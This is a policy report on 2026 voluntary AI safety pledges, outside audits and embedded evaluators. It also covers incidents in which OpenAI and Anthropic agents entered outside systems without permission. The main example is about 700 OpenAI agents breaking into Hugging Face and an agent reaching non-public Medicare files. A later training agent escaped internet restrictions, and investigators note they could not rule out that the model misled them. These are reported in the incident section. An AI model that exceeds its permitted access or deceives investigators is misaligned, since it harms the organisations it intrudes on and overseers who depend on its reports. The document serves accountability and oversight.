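The audit results go to the company's own board, and the four layers don't require the company to publish them or send them to the government. The Accord is weaker here than the 2023 commitments, under which companies promised to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limits. Zuckerberg argued that the audits and reviews should give people more confidence in the technology (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), but people would largely have to trust the directors who read the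 reports.

There is no penalty for breaking the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". He also said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

### The dates agreed in December

Members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the Accord. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attended in its place. The White House issued a statement afterwards, with wording that is firmer in some places than in others. Reuters quoted most of the statement in a story carried by CNA (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted the sentence about a roadmap more fully in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

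| Step | Date | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" to do it |
| Announce a "roadmap and timeline" for internal technical controls | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" to announce it |
| Have minimum internal standards for internal controls in place | 31 January 2027 | The signatories "committed" to it |
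| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 | The companies "will aim to" do it |

The wording is weakest for the only step in which anyone judges whether a company has kept its pledges. A company whose committee had not met by the end of January could say that it had aimed to hold the meeting, and it would have broken no promise. Even if the committee does meet, the company's own directors will review its compliance.

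The order of the steps is also odd, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the auditors to check against. They promised in September to implement internal controls, but by the end of December they need only announce a plan to do so. The phrase "minimum internal standards" leaves it unclear whether all six companies will share one set or each will write its own.

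Even so, the dates make the Accord easier to check, because in September nobody could have said when a company was late in hiring an auditor. From 1 January, a journalist or member of Congress can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative.

### Early access to unreleased models

The Accord does not let the government examine models directly. The government had sought that ability four months earlier through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to the signing.

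Under the order, a developer can choose to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" up to 30 days before wider release, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, runs the scheme's classified benchmarks. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) advised companies to follow the development of these benchmarks closely, because they will help determine which models count as covered. The developer and the government may also jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

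The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has much of the testing experience. It already had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for national security risks before release, especially in cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected that assessments under the order might build on this work. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to share early versions of their models too (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*).

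Under this arrangement, government staff can run their own tests on a model, using benchmarks that the developer did not write, and compare the results with the developer's claims. But a developer can decline to take part, and one that does take part needs no government approval to release its model, even if the model does very badly on the tests. Because the benchmarks are classified, outsiders cannot judge whether they measure the right things or whether the government made good use of what it learnt.

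Ropes & Gray (2026), also a law firm, described the order as "voluntary in form" and stressed how much institutional machinery it created. Once a government has secure channels, trained testers and regular access, a company that refuses to take part will stand out. A later Congress could also make the existing process compulsory far more easily than it could create one. The administration has shown no wish to make it compulsory. In the opening section of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump credited American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

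### The Paris call and the Dumfries House Principles

Two more documents followed the Accord before the end of 2026, both from Europe. On 9 November, at a meeting convened by French President Emmanuel Macron, governments and companies announced the Paris call for AI safety and security. The heads of state or government of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it. Executives from ten companies also signed, according to a Canadian government list relayed by the Turkish newspaper Sabah in *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026): Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. So did four civil-society groups, including SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management.

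Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which make up two-thirds of the Accord's company signatories, are not on that list. Neither are the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. The British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the meeting, but their countries are not on the list either. The call is still open to new signatories.

Its signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, accept responsibility and accountability, and share information and early warnings. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) summarises further details from the French presidency. Developers would disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations would cover both malicious use and loss of control, and results that were not sensitive would go into a public directory. If created, that directory would give outsiders information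 that the Accord's audits will not. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

The Dumfries House Principles began in September, when King Charles III held a meeting for technology executives at his house in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then ran several months of confidential talks, as IT-Online reported in *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies that helped develop the text, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). The King launched the ten principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December.

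Freedom Bunker reported in *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) that no company had formally signed them. Royal sources argued that the companies had shown their support by helping with the draft and attending the launch. Freedom Bunker listed Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce and Arm among the companies at the launch, but not Meta or xAI.

Some of the principles are more pointed than anything in the Accord. Under one, humans must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty, and not just approve it as a formality. Another states that "technical power confers no right to govern". The text also calls for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, AI that copies itself and attacks on critical systems. But the Ditchley Foundation did not intend to prescribe a system of regulation, and companies do not have to report what they do in response.

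| Pledge | Companies that signed | Role of governments | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7, later 16 | The Biden administration secured them | None, though companies said they would start at once |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first | Britain and South Korea announced them | A safety framework by February 2025 |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 | President Trump signed | None at first; four steps dated in December |
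| Paris call, November 2026 | 10 | Six governments signed | None in the French announcement |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | None formally | The British prime minister attended the launch | None |

At the September meeting at Dumfries House, Huang argued that each company is responsible for deploying AI safely, an approach he preferred to a coordinated pause. The same idea appears in the first sentence of the Accord, which he signed later that month. He also told the journalist Ezra Klein that if laboratories could not make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down", but none of the five pledges gives anyone the power to do that.

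Britain hopes to turn these voluntary texts into a firmer global agreement on AI. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants to use the country's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to negotiate it. Leaders would ratify the agreement at a summit in Manchester in November 2027.

### Influence without authority

Supporters of pledges argue that a government can change what companies do before it has the legal power to compel them. The Accord offers some evidence for this. Within weeks of several embarrassing incidents, six competing companies had promised to stop their models from entering other people's systems, and two months later they accepted dates for the first steps. If they meet those dates, the minimum standards will be in place about four months after the signing. By comparison, the Biden administration said in 2023 that it would seek legislation, but more than three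 years later the federal government was still relying mainly on voluntary promises.

Another argument for pledges is that developers know their own models better than any official does. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the Accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the Accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thought it left other governance questions unanswered. But as Braithwaite warned about drug companies, a firm that is better able to check itself may not be more willing to do so.

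A pledge may also become the basis for a law. The signatories accepted that in time it "may make sense to codify these steps", and a legislature could copy the four layers with little rewriting. Some US states and the European Union have already passed laws that build on companies' own safety frameworks. But the people involved in the Accord disagree about whether it is a first step. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated the job as done, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

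It is hard to tell how much influence the government gained. Companies had already adopted or promised parts of the Accord, so keeping those parts will be little evidence that signing it at the White House changed what they did. The 2023 scores have the same weakness, because a company can earn points for things it would have done anyway. Better evidence would be a company hiring an outside auditor or delaying a model because of its pledge to the president, but no such case is publicly known so far.

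Influence of this kind also depends on a believable threat of stricter control, as in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, because a company that expects no law has little to lose by missing a deadline. Trump weakened that threat on the day of the signing by vowing not to "stifle" the technology. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

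In the five-firm illustration, outside auditors might raise the chance of catching a breach from one in four to three in four, but the expected penalty is still zero because the fine is zero. Bad publicity could replace a fine, but only if the public learns of the breach, and the auditors report to the board rather than to the public.

US law may fill a little of this gap. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, could in principle pursue a company that misled customers about its safety audits. But it would need a misleading claim to act on, and a company that quietly failed to hire an auditor might never have made one.

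Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the dangers. He objected that developers make unsafe decisions while the American public bears the consequences. Enforcing the Accord would only partly address this objection, because the six companies will write the detailed standards at their own meetings, where the public has no guaranteed seat.

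## The 2026 agent incidents: who investigated and who answered

Before six companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic had entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Two of the incidents have unusually full public records, and both involved OpenAI. In one, agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In the other, an agent got into a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

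### Hugging Face: the victim spoke first

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew | Who chose the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw agents behaving in unauthorised ways | That team | Nobody outside OpenAI heard of it |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected them | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The public | Hugging Face |
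| 20 July | OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents | OpenAI, which told Hugging Face | – |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public | OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its report, and two research groups published theirs | The public | OpenAI and the two groups |

OpenAI had warning signs before the intrusion. It admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the team's observations in May should have triggered an earlier response. On 5 July, after agents had caused an outage, OpenAI's security staff opened an incident. The people leading that response didn't know about the wider problem, so they repaired the affected system and testing resumed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

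An internal alert started OpenAI's investigation on 19 July, and the company's first public statement (OpenAI, 2026) stressed that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. But Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, noted that OpenAI learnt it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI went public within about a day. Staying silent would have been risky, because Hugging Face had already been investigating for several days and had publicly blamed an AI agent.

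OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests. It says the system it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learnt from this incident.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its understanding of the breach. It also asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research works on AI safety. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the two groups' analysis is 91 pages long and OpenAI's own is 37.

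Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI for six days in total, under terms detailed in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI defined the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the researchers read came from the last week of that period. Their seven agreed questions covered, among other things, which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they were doing.

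The agreement excluded the warning signs in May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and how it handled the incident. The researchers could therefore establish much about what the agents had done, but not whether managers should have stopped them, a question on which the public has only OpenAI's account.

Within these limits, OpenAI was fairly generous. It handed over more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. When METR pointed out gaps in its early drafts, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied fuller data. But the team could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using that model too.

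The records were so long that the team had to hand much of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR caught several of the agents' mistakes, expected that it had missed others, and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it.

METR took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. METR responded by stating on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it.

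In a footnote, the investigators acknowledged that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and wrote that this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their findings. But investigators who depend on developers' invitations have to consider how their work will affect future invitations, even when developers don't pay them.

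The report still gave the public much more information than OpenAI's July statements had. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face had published its own account of when it cut the agents off, so that important date could be checked against an independent source.

METR had described a more ambitious investigation in a proposal dated 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that a full investigation would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months. On the forum LessWrong, a reader responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*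 blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents.

### Medicare: 84 days to an email

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew | Who chose the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent got into non-public files on the Medicare statistics portal | Apparently nobody | – |
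| August | OpenAI found the access while reviewing old agent activity | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal | The agency, and ministers some days later | OpenAI |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York | The public | The Australian government |
| 6 October | OpenAI testified to a parliamentary committee | The public | The committee |
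| 10 November | The government published a review's 18 recommendations | The public, though not the findings | The Australian government |

The damage was small. The agent had been researching public spending on medicines, and OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names but no patient records. Ministers were angrier about the delay in notifying them. OpenAI had sent its notice to a publicly available email address (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). In early September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman in California to discuss collaborating on advanced models (The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*). The government received formal notice of the breach only about a week later.

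The government was responsible for some of the delay after that. The email took several days to reach the national cyber security centre, and a minister and the prime minister heard of it only then, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which drew on the BBC.

Australian politicians had mixed success in getting the companies to appear. A Senate inquiry led by the Greens asked Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to testify (Stan, *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify*, 2026). Neither company would attend the inquiry's hearing on 1 October (The Straits Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1*, 2026). Five days later, both sent executives to a separate committee of both houses of parliament. Altman declined that invitation too, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's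 chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney in his place.

Kwon apologised. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but that he now thought it better to warn people with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed Australia "might not have discovered" the breach without OpenAI's email.

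The government could investigate its own computers without OpenAI's permission. It set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. In September, Marles described the agent's contact with three other government websites as "entirely normal" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*), but by the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites.

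The prime minister's department ran the review with several other agencies. These included Services Australia, which runs the portal and had failed to notice the intrusion (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations but withheld the full report, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. Marles said the report made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Without the full report, nobody outside government can reconcile his statement with Kwon's testimony.

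OpenAI is not expected to face a penalty in Australia. The federal police told parliament they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The regulator and criminal offence under consideration would deal with future cases.

### What other companies disclosed

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during faulty tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Anthropic's earliest cases therefore took about as long to become public as the Medicare breach did. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Sydney hearing that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar breach of Australian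 government sites (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

Kwon said OpenAI was going back through activity since November 2025 and had notified more than 100 organisations. The company was spending over $500,000 a day on the review, which covered about 50 petabytes of data. A company that searches harder will find more, so OpenAI's longer list does not prove that its agents behaved worse than Anthropic's.

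Mascellino listed Meta, but not Google, among the companies that had reported incidents. Google's agents may have stayed within bounds, or Google may have searched less thoroughly than the others or kept its findings private. Each developer searches its own records by its own method, so outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

### Pauses the companies ordered themselves

The most expensive consequences for the companies so far have been self-imposed. Besides pausing training in August, OpenAI shut down the research model behind the attack and moved staff to security work. The company itself judged the new controls good enough for its largest run to go ahead on 28 August.

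Just over three weeks later, on 20 September, an agent in training got round OpenAI's internet restrictions again, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press linked this second pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, and news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra followed within days. OpenAI deserves credit for stopping again, but the September escape is evidence that it had restarted too soon in August.

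Anthropic announced narrower measures on 31 August. It had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board received regular briefings on the new controls after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also promised in July to take its completed review to that committee and to the Safety Advisory Group. Its August post mentioned neither group, so the public does not know whether either body challenged management.

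### Questions from Washington

On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman with 16 questions and a deadline of 1 October. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he also demanded records of how OpenAI had handled rogue agents, which METR's agreement had excluded. He called it "reckless" to continue testing after detecting the behaviour. OpenAI says the people who restarted the tests did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. Internal messages from those weeks could help confirm or refute this, but no outsider has published them.

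Hawley also objected that METR and Redwood could not question the main model and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it (MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*). His complaint about the redactions goes further than METR's own statement about them. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cyber security agencies the information they would need to assess its models. OpenAI replied to both senators by pointing to the investigation it had already carried out and its published report (Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

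An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it may not be a response to the agent incidents. None of these American inquiries is publicly known to have led to a penalty.

### Good faith and control over the timing

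A defender of the companies can point out that they disclosed embarrassing failures and stopped valuable work without an order from anyone. The Medicare email is the best evidence for this view. Hugging Face had already gone public when OpenAI came forward, but Australia did not know about the Medicare breach, and OpenAI could probably have kept it secret. The 100 or more other notices also support this view, as does OpenAI's decision to let METR return when the first data proved incomplete.

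Critics can still object that OpenAI controlled too much. It chose when to tell Australia, which weeks METR could examine and when training was safe to resume. These choices had consequences for other people. For at least ten days after OpenAI discovered the breach, Services Australia did not know that a portal was vulnerable, so it could not check or repair it.

The record supports the critics' claims about control more strongly than it supports either side's claims about motive. OpenAI improved after the criticism. Kwon told the hearing that it now notifies victims at once, and that it had warned the New South Wales government of another case within 48 hours. But he described the earlier approach as an attempt to find "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions", and the new approach is also voluntary. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta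 OpenAI* notes that Australian law still leaves companies entirely free to decide whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report them.

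## Outside evaluators, employees and campaign groups

METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave it access, and most outside evaluators also depend on developers for access. They can test a model freely if its developer has put the weights online. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen done without the developers' involvement. With a closed model, the developer decides who may test it, which version they see and for how long.

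A company can also turn evaluators away. In September 2026, Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for pre-release testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. *AI Round-Up* (2026), by the law firm Fladgate, called this a first for a major model. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive promised other outsiders permanent access to the company.

### What the contracts allow

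OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes from its agreements with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing their research, and the agreements made both the testers' work and the terms themselves confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy and cited several reports it had approved, but outsiders can't tell whether it blocked any others.

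OpenAI offers every tester money or free use of its models, and payment never depends on the result. Some testers, including METR, decline the money. Those that accept it still have a reason not to upset OpenAI, one of their few possible clients. "The problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

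Evaluators have still changed what developers do. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that someone could do by retraining it, and asked outsiders to review the method. OpenAI changed the retraining in response and explained why it rejected some recommendations. Evaluators can also criticise developers publicly, as METR (2026) did in May 2026 when it concluded that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk.

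### A proposal for full audits

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described a more demanding system. Auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The Hugging Face attack six months later was a good argument for including internal models, since most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

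The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in how much the auditor must take on trust. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors mainly assess a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more unpublished information and look at the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

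Suppose a developer claims that it monitors all its agents. At the first level, an auditor might test the monitor on records the company had selected. At the second, the auditor might choose the records and question the staff who respond to alarms. At the fourth, the auditor would also have to establish that the company was not running other agents that the monitor did not cover.

Auditors would get more access at higher levels. They could examine the model's internal workings, training methods, the allocation of computing power and records of decisions, and could interview staff. To protect trade secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its premises.

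Brundage and colleagues also want to stop developers shopping around for a lenient auditor. They propose standard contract terms, public disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor. A non-profit body, with standards approved by government, could strip bad auditors of their accreditation. This body would be modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

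The proposal acknowledges that audits are costly and that a careful developer could fall behind rivals that skip them. An audit also needs a meaningful standard to check against, which frontier AI mostly lacks. Some of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to gain from a market in audits. That is a reason to examine their case closely, though few other people know the work as well.

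### Amodei's essay and the promise of employee-level access

In June 2026 Dario Amodei called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, The Decoder reported. In his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", he asked for something companies could start without a law. He proposed outside evaluators with permanent access, common safety standards among the leading developers, and cooperation between democratic and authoritarian governments. He also wanted a narrow antitrust exemption so that competitors could coordinate on safety, Fladgate noted. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and thought people might see them as an attempt to shut out new competitors.

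Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match it. Later that month, the White House Accord included a looser promise to use an external auditor or evaluator.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk directly to staff. They can therefore check whether a company keeps its commitments, which someone testing a finished model cannot do.

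Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business, Faculty. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations, although it admitted that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

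METR is a more independent choice. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026)). Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings and could require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR could dispute in public. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers published.

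### The first embedded assessment

METR published its first results on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

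The same day, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), after reading a private version of the report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR could therefore disagree with Anthropic on a question that matters under the company's own safety policy. It is harder for outside scientists to judge which of them is right, because much of the evidence is redacted. The redactions may be justified, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could make the danger worse. But readers then have to rely on METR's judgement and reputation, and Anthropic's executives can still reject its view.

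### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, shortly after California had sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of "deep access" to internal models and systems. The assignments differ widely from one another and from those at Anthropic:

| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Terms |
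|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk, incidents and company practices | Employee-like access; no approval needed to publish, subject to redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological risks in the August Risk Report | Limited access; needs approval to publish |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Model tests, alignment and safeguards | At an early stage, with more limited rights than METR |
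| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
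| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that the company had not kept Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read its internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they may speak to. None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thought the agreements might well satisfy the Accord, which requires much less than the pledge.

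OpenAI describes this as a first phase and has already agreed with Transluce on plans for a longer assessment with deeper access in early 2027. Under the terms, OpenAI may not demand a redaction from Apollo just because a finding is unfavourable. But if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

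Better access would not remove all the uncertainty. Apollo, for example, will examine the claim that OpenAI's models have never tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use, but a search that finds no attempts may have missed some. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much about a model outside the test settings.

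Competitors may also begin to check each other. Fladgate reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a legally binding agreement to probe each other's commercially available models. The agreement would be firmer than a pledge, but it would not cover unreleased research models like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

### Employees as a source of pressure

Embedded evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI punished a leak or useful cooperation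 without seeing the evidence behind the dismissals. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would make an evaluator's interviews less useful, whichever account is true.

The law gives such employees only partial protection. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators, so an employee who takes the same concern to METR would need protection from another source, perhaps METR's agreement with the developer.

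Employees have more influence when they act together, because frontier developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. In July 2026, AI company employees issued an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later, after several researchers had left Anthropic and warned of existential danger, Amodei published an essay with almost the same title. The staff may well have influenced him, but he also cited the Hugging Face attack, which could have prompted the essay by itself.

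Employees do not always use this power to push for caution. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Their threat helped reverse the board's decision, and he was back within days.

### Grades from a campaign group

The Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models in 2023, tries to influence companies by ranking them. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of independent experts grades companies using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the Future of Life Institute (2025) questionnaire, OpenAI named METR, Apollo and other outside testers, while another company said it worked with outside organisations but preferred not to name them.

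The December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D-minus. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers companies' plans for keeping control of AI that surpasses humans.

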